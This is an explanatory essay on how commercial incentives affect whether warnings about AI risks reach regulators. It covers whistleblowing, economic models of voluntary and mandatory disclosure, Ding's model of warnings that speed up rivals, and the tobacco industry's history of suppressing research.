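# How commercial incentives affect whether AI risk warnings reach regulators and decision makers

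## Risk warnings and the path from developer to government

An AI risk warning is a public or confidential statement that an AI system or practice may cause serious harm. The harm might be a cyberattack that a model helps someone carry out, a biological weapon it helps someone design, or damage from a system its makers can no longer control. A warning can come before anything has gone wrong, when it is most useful. An incident report is a notice to an authority that a system has already caused harm or nearly did.

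Many warnings begin inside the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Staff there work with a model before anyone outside can use it, so they often see a danger first. In 2025, for example, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These companies also sell the models, compete for customers and raise money from investors. Governments can order changes that a company would not make voluntarily, but officials rarely see what the testers see. Whether a warning reaches officials, and whether it is still intact when it does, depends partly on who would lose money because of it.

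### Who gives the warning

Sometimes the company itself gives the warning through a voluntary disclosure, which is a release of information that no law requires. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a programme to help defenders patch the affected systems. A company that gives such a warning knows more than any other sender, and it also chooses the timing, wording and amount of detail.

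Staff can also give warnings as whistleblowers, insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, such as the company's board or a regulator. Staff at frontier developers have asked for more freedom to do this, most visibly in the "Right to Warn" open letter of 2024. One reason is a gap in the law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that many whistleblower statutes protect reports of lawbreaking, but a company can release a model against its own safety policy without breaking any law.

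The remaining group is outside researchers at universities, non-profits and testing firms, many of whom are independent of the developer. But companies' terms of service often forbid the kind of testing that safety research needs, and researchers who do it anyway risk a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a "safe harbor" from these penalties. Even with that protection, researchers could test only the systems a company lets them access, and Bengio and colleagues note that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than any publicly available.

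### Five places where a warning can fail

Disaster researchers have long divided warning systems into parts to find where they fail. Mileti and Peek (2000), writing about nuclear power plants, separate the detection of a hazard, the management of the emergency and the response of the public. The plant's own personnel are chiefly responsible for detecting the hazard and judging whether it threatens the public. AI developers have the same role, but they are usually also racing competitors to market. For AI warnings, a finer division into five steps is useful: someone looks for the danger, someone speaks up about it, the message gets out of the company, an official with authority understands it, and the official acts.

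A hypothetical developer, Pellman, plans to launch a new model in five weeks. Nobody there knows whether the model could break into the control software that runs water-treatment plants. Finding out would take outside specialists, a replica of a plant's network and about a month, so the launch date is an obvious reason to skip the test. A company that delays a launch for extra testing can lose market share to less cautious competitors. If Pellman never schedules the test, it will have no result to hide.

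A company might run a safety test because it fears a lawsuit or because an insurer refuses cover without one. Bommasani and colleagues mention insurance as a way to make companies carry costs that would otherwise fall on the public. But liability for AI harms remains unclear, because a victim may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice. Liability can also discourage testing. A plaintiff's lawyer can request written test results, so a company may choose not to test if it expects courts to punish concealing a risk more than not knowing about it.

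Suppose that Pellman runs the test anyway, and on the third attempt the model gets into the replica network. The test engineer who reads the log owns shares in Pellman. She hopes to sell them after the next funding round, and a delayed launch would lower their price. She also has a financial reason to speak up, since the shares would be worth very little if a Pellman model shut down a city's water. But the sale is only months away and the accident may never happen, so someone this close to selling has more financial reason to stay silent than to speak.

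A potential whistleblower weighs more than money. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report each appeared in 40 to 80% of the cases. The fear was reasonable, since employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67% of cases. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have had moral reasons for coming forward, whatever other motives they had.

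The engineer's memo reaches Pellman's chief executive in the middle of a fundraising round. Warning the government or the public might frighten investors and help Pellman's rivals. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, describes how a warning lets defenders protect themselves but also lets competitors infer how far the developer has got, which may lead them to speed up. But a serious accident would hurt the whole industry, and Pellman cannot patch the water plants itself, so to prevent one it has to tell someone who can. Ding argues that a developer may accept faster rivals to avoid this shared loss, even if it has no other motive for giving a warning. A confidential channel, which carries a warning to officials or defenders without making it public, reduces the risk of speeding up rivals. Pellman uses one to send a two-page note to a government office.

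The note records "elevated performance on industrial control tasks". This is true, but an official without a technical background could read it without learning that the model can break into a waterworks. Pellman's lawyers had a reason to write it that way, because a plainer sentence might have led to new regulation. But Pellman also hopes to sell its model to water utilities, and wary customers will want independent confirmation that the danger is under control. The official can't confirm this without understanding what the danger was. The need for customers' trust therefore gives Pellman a reason to explain the danger, at least once it has a fix to show.

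Even if a colleague translates the warning and the office has the power to demand a delay, the official still has to use that power. Pellman fears a rule that would delay every later launch, and its representatives can argue that the evidence is thin, that the test was artificial, and that a competitor abroad will release the same capability by summer. Some of these arguments may be correct. Bengio and colleagues call the official's position an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can lock in bad rules, while waiting for proof can leave people exposed to harm. Pellman's attitude would change if the rule also applied to its rivals. It has already paid for the test, so it would gain if they had to pay too, and it might then ask the official to act.

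The number of steps matters because a warning can be lost at each one. If a warning has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent steps, about a third of warnings get all the way through (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A perfect whistleblower law that made the second step certain would raise the figure only to 41%. These numbers are invented, and real steps are surely not independent, because the same launch date can create pressure at several of them. If failures cluster in this way, more than a third of warnings might get through overall, but the lost ones would be concentrated where the most money was at stake.

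### Why officials depend on developers

Pellman's official could not have found the danger alone. Developers know which data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how a model performed on internal tests. They keep much of this private, partly for legitimate reasons such as security and trade secrets. A university or an agency cannot easily rebuild the model to check, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

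Regulators depend most on developers for information about models that a company uses only internally. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators have no independent way to find out that such systems exist, let alone what they can do. An agency also needs facts about a system's computing power, capabilities and use to show that the system falls under its authority, but it cannot legally compel the company to hand over those facts until it has shown this. Several governments have begun to require safety disclosures and incident reports, but the rules are too new for anyone to know how well they work.

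Regulatory capture is the process by which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. It can happen when the industry knows more, and cares more, than everyone else. The idea comes mainly from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He thought they usually want protection from new competitors most, because it is worth more to them than a subsidy that new competitors would share. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not approved any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

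Stigler overstated the case. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, observe that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", that businesses often fight costly rules and lose, and that within a few years of his article the United States had removed much of the regulation he described, including airline regulation. Capture is also hard to prove. A rule that an industry likes may still be a good rule, so the industry's approval does not establish capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) repeat this caution in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, drawing on earlier work on how to measure capture.

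In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) defined information capture as the use of excessive information, and of the costs of dealing with it, to gain control over rulemaking. US law requires an agency to consider everything that participants submit but places almost no limit on how much they submit. A well-funded company can therefore file so many technical comments that smaller groups run out of time and money and drop out. Wagner stresses that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, or when nobody intends it.

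Information capture can also be defined more broadly, in a way that suits AI better, as any influence a company gains because officials depend on it for technical information. Both Pellman's two vague pages and four thousand pages of raw logs would count. Tran and colleagues trace the worry about AI to regulators' dependence on expertise that the firms they regulate are often best placed to produce.

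### Three views of what profit does

People disagree about how commercial incentives affect AI risk warnings. Some believe profit suppresses warnings, because a warning can delay a launch, worry investors and lead to regulation. Others believe companies issue warnings for commercial reasons, either to advertise a product's power or to encourage rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. Still others believe commercial interest sometimes favours disclosure, because companies also lose money through lawsuits, departing customers and accidents that discredit the whole industry.

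All three can be true of the same company in the same year. The chief executive of OpenAI raised the second after Anthropic's announcement of April 2026, when he called the presentation "fear-based marketing", though as a competitor he had commercial reasons of his own. The worry about helpful rules is older. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) follows Stigler in arguing that laws written for one technology tend to entrench the large firms they are supposed to restrain.

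If the profit motive mainly suppresses warnings, companies should be withholding those about products close to launch, which are expensive to issue. If warnings are mainly marketing, they should emphasize the model's capabilities and cost the company little. If commercial interest often favours disclosure, companies should disclose more where courts hold them liable and customers can check what they say.

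### The warnings nobody sees

Checking these expectations is hard because a successfully suppressed warning leaves little or no evidence. If Pellman's engineer had deleted her draft, the public record would look the same as if the model had been harmless or nobody had run the test. Even if ten warnings were known and all had reached a regulator, the total number of warnings could be ten or a thousand.

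Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people who succeeded in getting a report through, because they drew their 30 cases at random from published lists of notable whistleblowers. Failed reports and unreported wrongdoing often never become public. To compensate, Beri and Baker took notes on colleagues who knew and kept quiet, but these were too sparse to publish as data. The missing cases also make their retaliation figure hard to interpret. Dramatic cases with vengeful employers may be more likely to become famous, which would push the figure up. But the people with the most to fear may never have spoken up, so they would be missing from the sample.

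One remedy is to ask people who stayed silent. Miceli and Near (1985) did so in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, using questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations. Employees who had seen apparent wrongdoing were more likely to report it when the evidence was convincing and the matter was serious. This is discouraging for AI, because the danger is often a forecast and the evidence is often a test log that experts interpret differently.

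Economic models based on the theory of voluntary disclosure can show when companies would profit from staying silent, but not how often they do. Older industries provide better evidence because lawsuits eventually exposed company files. Those files showed that tobacco firms had privately confirmed harms they disputed in public. Bommasani and colleagues draw on this history but add that AI companies may not have the same motives.

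The evidence from AI itself is newer and less complete. Cases of staff who gave warnings show what happened to them afterwards, while contracts, company policies and laws show what a potential whistleblower faces before speaking. Incident records make it possible to compare what a company disclosed with what outsiders later found, and the companies' own warnings can be compared with their products and their requests to lawmakers. Data on lobbying and expert evidence are relevant to the last two steps, where officials interpret a warning and decide what to do. Surveys and experiments on public trust are relevant too, since an official who expects voters to care has more reason to act, although what people tell pollsters about AI may differ considerably from what they would vote on.

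## Economic models of disclosure

Since at least the early 1980s, economists have studied whether a company can profit from hiding bad news about its own product. The best-known early result was that, under certain conditions, hiding bad news does not work, and a company will disclose everything it knows even if no law requires it. Much of the later research explains why real companies still keep quiet. Each explanation depends on a condition that frontier AI developers may or may not meet.

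### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller may label the box or leave it blank, but may not lie. Suppose buyers start by paying for a blank box as if it held 50 apples. Sellers with more than 50 will then add labels. The remaining blank boxes hold fewer apples on average, so buyers pay less for them, and a seller with 45 apples now gains by adding a label too. This continues until only the empty boxes are blank. Economists call this unravelling. By the end, buyers assume the worst that a seller's statement allows, so they take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six.

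The result holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the same customers again and so has the most to gain from misleading them. It also suggests that if lying is already illegal, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing. Milgrom (1981) reached a similar conclusion in *Good News and Bad News* about what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision maker. One of his examples is a regulated firm facing a regulator. The regulator's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that any facts the firm withholds are very unfavourable. The firm's best reply is to disclose everything.

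If this argument were complete, Pellman, the hypothetical developer whose model can break into the software of water-treatment plants, would gain nothing by staying silent. An official who knew that Pellman had tested the model for this ability, but received no result, should conclude that the model had broken in, because Pellman would have sent proof if it had failed. Pellman would then have a commercial interest in disclosure even if no one sued and no customers left.

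But the argument depends on strong assumptions. Grossman limits it to claims that a third party can check at no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. Milgrom's regulator must be able to tell when the firm is withholding something. For qualities that nobody can check cheaply, Grossman suggests a warranty. A buyer cannot verify how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down. The seller can therefore guarantee it against breakdowns, and buyers will suspect a seller who refuses. The equivalent for a frontier developer would be a promise to pay for any damage its model causes. This promise would be worth little for the worst accidents, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

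### Where unravelling stops

Even a modest cost of disclosure stops the process early. Suppose a label costs as much as ten apples. If every seller with fewer than 20 apples leaves the box blank, blank boxes hold ten apples on average and sell for the value of ten. A seller with 20 apples nets the same amount after paying for a label, so labelling gains nothing, and sellers with fewer than 20 do better by staying silent. If a label costs as much as 30 apples, the cut-off rises to 60.

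The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia included a cost of disclosing information in his 1983 model of company disclosure. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) summarises the result: a manager releases information above some threshold of quality and withholds it below. Sending a report to a regulator now costs little, so a technology company's main disclosure cost is usually what its competitors can learn. Dangerous AI capabilities complicate this because they are bad news to a regulator but also show competitors that the developer has made progress.

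Silence is also safer for a company when its audience does not know what to ask. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist whose customers are partly unaware that the product could have a harmful effect. The larger the unaware share, the less likely the company is to disclose. An official who has never imagined a chatbot opening a sluice gate will infer nothing from Pellman's silence about sluice gates. This is a serious problem for new technology, because the developer often discovers a possible danger before anyone else has thought of it.

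Competition can discourage disclosure, although Grossman thought it fairly obvious that sellers in a market with free entry would disclose. In a model that the economist V. Joseph Hotz helped to develop, firms sometimes hide their quality even when disclosure costs nothing, because better-informed customers compare products more closely, which intensifies price competition and lowers the firms' profits.

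The audience also has to draw the right conclusions from what it sees. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which people could delegate decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Participants who saw each system's accuracy were good at avoiding the poor ones. In another condition, participants saw all the relevant information but still delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They lost around 20% compared with delegating every decision. A regulator has more time and training than consumers choosing a tool, but unravelling requires the audience to treat a missing number as the worst possible number, which is arguably harder than reading a number on a screen. Erlei and colleagues also point out that AI suppliers can publish favourable benchmark scores and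 say much less about limitations and safety risks.

### Rules that discourage testing

Now suppose that half the sellers have never counted their apples, and that buyers cannot tell which ones have. A box with no number on it might come from a seller who is hiding a low count or from one who has no idea. Buyers will pay for it as if it held about 41 apples, so any seller who has counted fewer than 41 can safely say nothing. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye studied this kind of partial disclosure in 1985. An AI developer is in the same position when outsiders do not know which tests it has run.

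*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a company that chooses whether to learn about its product's risks. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer earns 100 if customers know that it has not tested its model for some danger, 150 if a test shows that the model is safe, and 60 if a test shows that it is dangerous. The two results are equally likely, and the test costs 15. If the law requires the developer to publish whatever it finds, it earns 105 on average by testing, before subtracting the cost of the test. The developer doesn't test, because the extra 5 is less than the 15 the test costs.

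If the developer can keep bad news to itself, customers will be somewhat suspicious of any developer that publishes nothing, so silence earns perhaps 90 instead of 100. A developer that tests earns 150 or 90, an average of 120, while one that doesn't test earns 90. The test is now worth 30, so the developer runs it.

Requiring sellers to disclose test results can leave less to disclose, because sellers may choose not to test. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) describe the paradox that sellers will forgo testing and disclosure only where disclosure is mandatory. When the law requires sellers to publish any test results, a silent seller can credibly claim not to have tested. Without that law, customers suspect that a silent seller has tested and disliked the result.

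Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, but their defence of voluntary disclosure is weaker for AI warnings than for ordinary products. In their model, voluntary disclosure helps because more testing produces more good news for customers, whereas officials need to hear the bad news. A developer that tests in private might fix a danger without reporting it, which would be a benefit that the basic model leaves out.

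They also find that the choice of disclosure rule does not matter under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was. Customers who will always receive compensation do not need to know the risk. This reasoning may not hold for AI, because the people harmed may never have been customers and the company may be unable to pay them.

Penalties for silence can also reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies a seller who owes damages to buyers if caught hiding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of being caught increases. One likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has kept quiet. A fine paid to the government would not raise the price in this way, so the result probably applies more to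 private lawsuits than to regulators' fines.

These models support, in theory, a safe harbour that covers companies, meaning a promise that regulators will not punish a developer for a danger that it looked for, found and promptly reported. In the example above, bad news lowers the developer's earnings from 100 to 60. If penalties account for 25 of the lost 40, a safe harbour would raise earnings after a bad result to 85, and testing would be worth 17.5 even under mandatory disclosure. This is more than the test costs, so the developer would run it and the regulator would see the result.

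The argument against this promise is that it also makes it cheaper to build something dangerous. A regulator could also avoid the problem by ordering the tests directly. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if governments could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that governments know enough to do so. US rules, for instance, require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for anyone heavier. Listing the right tests for an AI model is even harder when nobody has established what the model can do.

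### A warning with two audiences

Ding's model of November 2026 adds a competitor to the audience for a developer's disclosures. A developer has finished a safety evaluation and privately knows whether it has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and whether it has reached a technical milestone. A developer that has reached the milestone is "advanced", although a rival could still catch up with it. Dangerous findings are more common among advanced developers, but others have them too. A developer with evidence can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning proves that the hazard exists but contains nothing about the milestone.

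Defenders respond to a warning by patching the vulnerable software or tightening access. The rival either keeps to its schedule or accelerates, for example by bringing forward a training run. Acceleration earns the rival more if the developer is advanced, because there is a valuable lead to compete for. It also costs money, and a confirmed hazard adds to the cost because accelerating is then riskier. Suppose acceleration costs the rival 4 in total and gains it 10 against an advanced developer but nothing against any other. The rival then breaks even if it believes there is a 40% chance that the developer is advanced. Ding calls this break-even belief *u*.

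The developer's side needs a few more symbols:

- *b* is what the developer gains from a warning, through better protection against a shared accident and through any outside reward.
- *k* is the cost of preparing the warning, such as validating the evidence and removing details that attackers could use. It is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum, *C*.
- K_H is what an advanced developer loses if the rival accelerates, and K_L is what any other developer loses. K_H is larger because an advanced developer has a lead to lose.
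- *q* is the share of developers with hazard evidence that are advanced.
- *x* is the probability that the rival accelerates after a warning.

A developer warns if the gain covers both the cost of the warning and the expected loss to the rival. Its probability of warning, *z*, is therefore:

z = (b − K·x) / C

This formula uses K_H for an advanced developer and K_L for any other developer. Since K_H is larger, advanced developers stay silent more often than others with the same evidence. The rival knows this, so a voluntary warning does less than a random finding would to convince it that the developer is advanced.

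If *q* is no higher than *u*, a warning never leads the rival to accelerate. The interesting case is when *q* is higher. The rival then accelerates with probability x = b / b†, up to a maximum of 1, where b† (read "b-dagger") is the gain from warning at which acceleration becomes certain:

b† = K_H + (1 − q) · u · (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

Ding assumes that the rival would not accelerate without news, and that preparing a warning is sometimes so expensive that no developer would issue one (*C* > b + K_H).

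With q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_L = 1, K_H = 2 and C = 5 (illustrative values, not Ding's own), the formula gives b† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) / 0.2 = 2.8. If a warning is worth b = 1.4 to the developer, the rival accelerates after half of all warnings. Advanced developers then warn in (1.4 − 2 × 0.5) / 5 = 8% of their hazard cases, and others in (1.4 − 1 × 0.5) / 5 = 18%. Weighting these rates by the two groups' shares, 60% and 40%, gives a warning rate of 12% across all hazard cases.

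The rival accelerates exactly half the time because only that rate keeps the chance that a warning comes from an advanced developer at 40%, where the rival has no reason to prefer either choice. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of developer would warn equally often. That chance would then be 60%, so the rival would want to accelerate every time. If it always accelerated, an advanced developer would lose 2 and gain only 1.4 by warning, so it would never warn. Every warning would then come from a developer with no valuable lead, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate.

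Suppose now that a government pays developers to report, and the gain from a warning rises to 2.1.

| Outcome | b = 1.4 | b = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers that warn, with hazard evidence | 8% | 12% |
| Other developers that warn, with hazard evidence | 18% | 27% |
| All hazard cases that lead to a warning | 12% | 18% |
| Warnings after which the rival accelerates | 50% | 75% |
| Rival's belief that a warning came from an advanced developer | 40% | 40% |
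| Hazard cases in which a warning leads to acceleration | 6% | 13.5% |

Warnings rise by half, but the overall rate of acceleration more than doubles, because it grows with the square of *b* as long as *b* is below b†. The payment draws more advanced developers into reporting, and the rival accelerates more often until its belief is back at 40%. An agency that only counted warnings and checked their technical quality would see more reports, all of them accurate, but would not detect that the race had sped up.

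### When warnings make accidents less likely

The value of the extra warnings depends on how much protection each one brings. In Ding's numerical illustration, patching after a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while acceleration by the rival raises it by 4. With these figures, a warning at b = 1.4 in the example above lowers the risk by 3 points and raises it by 2 on average (half of 4), a net reduction of 1 point. At b = 2.1 the two effects cancel out, and above that a voluntary warning makes an accident more likely than silence would. Total risk is lowest at b = 1.05, where developers warn in only 9% of hazard cases.

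Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident when developers receive no outside reward for giving them. If a developer gains only from preventing a shared accident, and is still willing to bear both the cost of the warning and the loss to its rival, it must expect the protection to outweigh the danger from a faster race. This guarantee fails if the developer gains something else from the warning, and Ding lists publicity, legal safe harbours and direct subsidies as possibilities. If people who see company warnings as marketing are right, the guarantee does not cover those warnings. It can also fail if a warning protects the developer's own users while the faster race endangers other people.

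A limited subsidy can still reduce the total risk if an accident would harm the developer much less than everyone else, because the developer then warns too seldom. If the developer already has enough to lose from an accident, any payment increases the risk. This applies when acceleration adds more risk than patching removes. The result concerns payments to companies and is of little use for judging the rewards that some governments pay to individual whistleblowers.

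### The case for confidential channels

Suppose developers can warn defenders only through a confidential channel that never leaks and protects people as well as a public warning would. The rival learns nothing, so it does not accelerate. In the example with b = 1.4, developers therefore report 1.4 / 5 = 28% of hazards instead of 12%.

In practice, a developer can usually choose between a public warning and a confidential report, though the confidential report may reach fewer defenders. If a confidential report is worth 1.2 to the developer and a public warning 1.4, developers without a valuable lead keep reporting in public, while advanced ones split between the two channels. The rival then accelerates after only 10% of public warnings, down from 50%, and total reports rise to about 25% of hazard cases. The rival's belief after a public warning is still 40%. In Ding's own illustration, adding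 the confidential channel increases the reduction in accident risk more than sixfold.

In this model, developers use the confidential route only if it is nearly as valuable to them as the public one. Paying the same reward for both keeps the difference in value constant as the reward grows, so even a large reward no longer makes the race steadily faster. If the confidential channel is the only one and reaches too few defenders, it can still be worse than public warnings. The model gives the public no role, so it omits what is lost when voters and journalists never hear about a danger.

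Forcing developers to publish every finding would create a different problem, because the rival would see every hazard that advanced developers found, its belief would rise to 60%, and it would accelerate every time. Ding instead suggests combining voluntary public warnings with confidential evaluation records that developers must give to an oversight body or external evaluator, which could then see which findings never became warnings. Developers would still have an incentive to avoid testing, and Ding acknowledges that mandatory rules may change which evaluations companies run.

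### Paying for safety before there is anything to report

Companies have to pay for tests before they learn of any risks, so the supply of warnings also depends on how much they invest in safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, considered whether the existing incentives from market forces, liability and regulation were strong enough. They found reasons to think that each would be too weak.

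Customers punish unsafe products only if they can recognise them, and few people can judge the safety of a complex machine-learning model. Liability is weak where harm is hard to trace, and some harm is too large for any company or insurer to cover. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. Market pressure, liability and regulation are all harder to apply because developers themselves may not know how risky their systems are.

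Competition weakens these incentives further. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals fall behind unless they do the same. They can all end up worse off, with riskier systems and roughly the same positions in the race. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on an advantage to being first, which does not always exist. They think the most plausible reason drug companies, which also value speed, do not race to the bottom is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make selling unsafe drugs expensive.

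*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) reaches more mixed conclusions. It models a developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, not the developer's. The developer decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. The developer gains from safety only because the agencies will pay more for a safer AI model.

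The agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each hopes to gain an advantage over the others. The developer may invest too little, because it pays for all its safety work but captures only part of the benefit. Tsoy's formulas illustrate the size of this gap when agencies pay a flat subscription and also train the model themselves. If the developer captures half the benefit and its safety data carry over only partly to the agencies' tasks (an exponent of 0.5 in the model), it collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would be willing to pay jointly for more data, but each bargains alone.

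The result does not depend on concealment, because every firm in the model knows how much the developer has invested. Minimum safety standards and audits can raise investment, though very strict ones may drive the developer out of the market or lead agencies to stop using its AI model. Larger fines for accidents also raise investment but lower profits, while subsidies require public money. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, so the encouraging part of the result applies to harms such as bad legal advice, but not to catastrophes such as Pellman's waterworks example. A customer's concern for its own reputation would poorly reflect the losses a catastrophe causes everyone else.

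### How well the assumptions fit AI

Grossman's argument about apples and Ding's argument about warnings both depend on evidence that outsiders can verify. This is realistic for some AI hazards. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the maintainers can reproduce the flaw and patch it. Evidence that a model would help a novice build a biological weapon is much harder to check, because nobody can run the full experiment.

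*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to describe how far the field is from measuring risk reliably. Most evaluations take place under simplified conditions, and their results are hard to convert into estimates of real-world risk. Flood models can be checked against records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that concern regulators have not happened, so there are no outcomes to check the estimates against. Small changes in uncertain inputs can also change the conclusion. A developer and a regulator could therefore read the same honest test report and disagree about whether it contains a warning. In that case, a company's silence reveals little about its results, and the company can call an alarming result inconclusive without lying.

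Independent certification might help, but certifiers have their own incentives. In the model of *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), a profit-maximising certifier leaves some sellers with no information about their own product, so disclosure is only partial. A regulator seeking to maximise transparency would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would then obtain a certificate and more information would reach the market. Likewise, an external evaluator that depends on developers' fees may not design the evaluation a government would want.

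Ding's model also has a single rival. The main results hold when that rival's costs are uncertain, except that the rival's belief now rises slightly with the subsidy. Adding more rivals would change the model more. A warning would be riskier for a developer because any of them might accelerate, but each rival would have less to gain because it would have to share the prize. It is not obvious which effect would be stronger.

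The size of a developer's lead also affects its incentive to publish warnings. If it were so far ahead that nobody could catch up, news of its progress would discourage rivals, giving it an extra reason to publish. In practice, warnings may also reveal progress directly. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview summarised the model's capabilities, so competitors did not have to infer them from the hazard alone. Ding finds no proof in the public record that the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. However, rivals do respond to news of progress. OpenAI reported that it had started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

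All of these models treat a company as one person with one set of interests. Askell and colleagues call the company that cares only about profit an abstraction and don't find it plausible. They use it as a worst case because other motives usually favour more caution, and they warn that treating companies as if they care only about profit can make it true. At Pellman, the engineer who reads the test log, the manager who scheduled the launch and the chief executive who is raising money would each put different numbers into Ding's formula, but the model includes only the chief executive's.

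A chief executive gains less from staying silent if an engineer might go to a regulator. A regulator who can expect to hear from staff is also closer to Milgrom's regulator, who can tell when a firm is withholding something. But by Polinsky and Shavell's argument, a chief executive who expects bad results to leak can decide not to commission the test, or can limit the results to so few people that nobody who might disagree sees them.

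## Evidence from older industries

Tobacco and oil companies did research that a cautious chief executive might prefer not to commission. Lawyers and journalists later obtained much of it, so historians can compare what these companies knew with what they told the public.

### Tobacco

Outside scientists had strong evidence against cigarettes by the mid-1950s. Two surgeons had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, larger studies followed in the early 1950s, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The cigarette companies' own research confirmed the harm, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Because the outside studies were already published, the companies had to persuade people that the question was still open as well as hide their own findings.

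In 1953 the tobacco companies turned to Hill & Knowlton, then the most influential public relations firm in the United States, as the historian Allan Brandt recounts in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*. The firm's head, John W. Hill, persuaded their chief executives to support science rather than shun it, and together they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes the strategy as amplifying sceptics and creating controversy among scientists. One executive explained, "Doubt is our product." Paying for research made the companies look responsible, and every call for more of it implied that the existing studies were inconclusive.

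The unravelling argument does not account for this strategy. The tobacco companies lied, which sellers in Grossman's model cannot do. They also gave officials a respectable reason not to assume the worst, since an official who waits for more research looks careful.

The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later the government first required cigarette packs to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger one, and they opposed a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. The weak federal rule then overrode stricter state efforts.

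Tobacco companies also offered voluntary agreements, for example on marketing. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) cites a 1989 planning document, prepared for a large UK-based tobacco company, as evidence that the industry knew these agreements did not work. The industry promoted them anyway to prevent binding rules and gain credibility with governments.

The internal evidence came out through a leak and then through the courts. In 1994 Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had worked on the files of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, gave outsiders copies of thousands of pages. The first research based on internal industry documents appeared the next year. In 1998 the four largest US companies settled lawsuits with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The settlements also required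 the companies to publish internal documents from the litigation. The resulting record is unusually full, but *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* notes that the companies still withhold some documents by claiming legal privilege or trade secrecy.

In 2000 Philip Morris became the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine is addictive, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018). In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that tobacco companies had "suppressed research" and "destroyed documents", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She also found that as late as 2005 the companies had still not admitted serious effects that they "recognized internally decades ago", in a passage quoted by CNNMoney (2006). She did not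 accept every charge, ruling for instance that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

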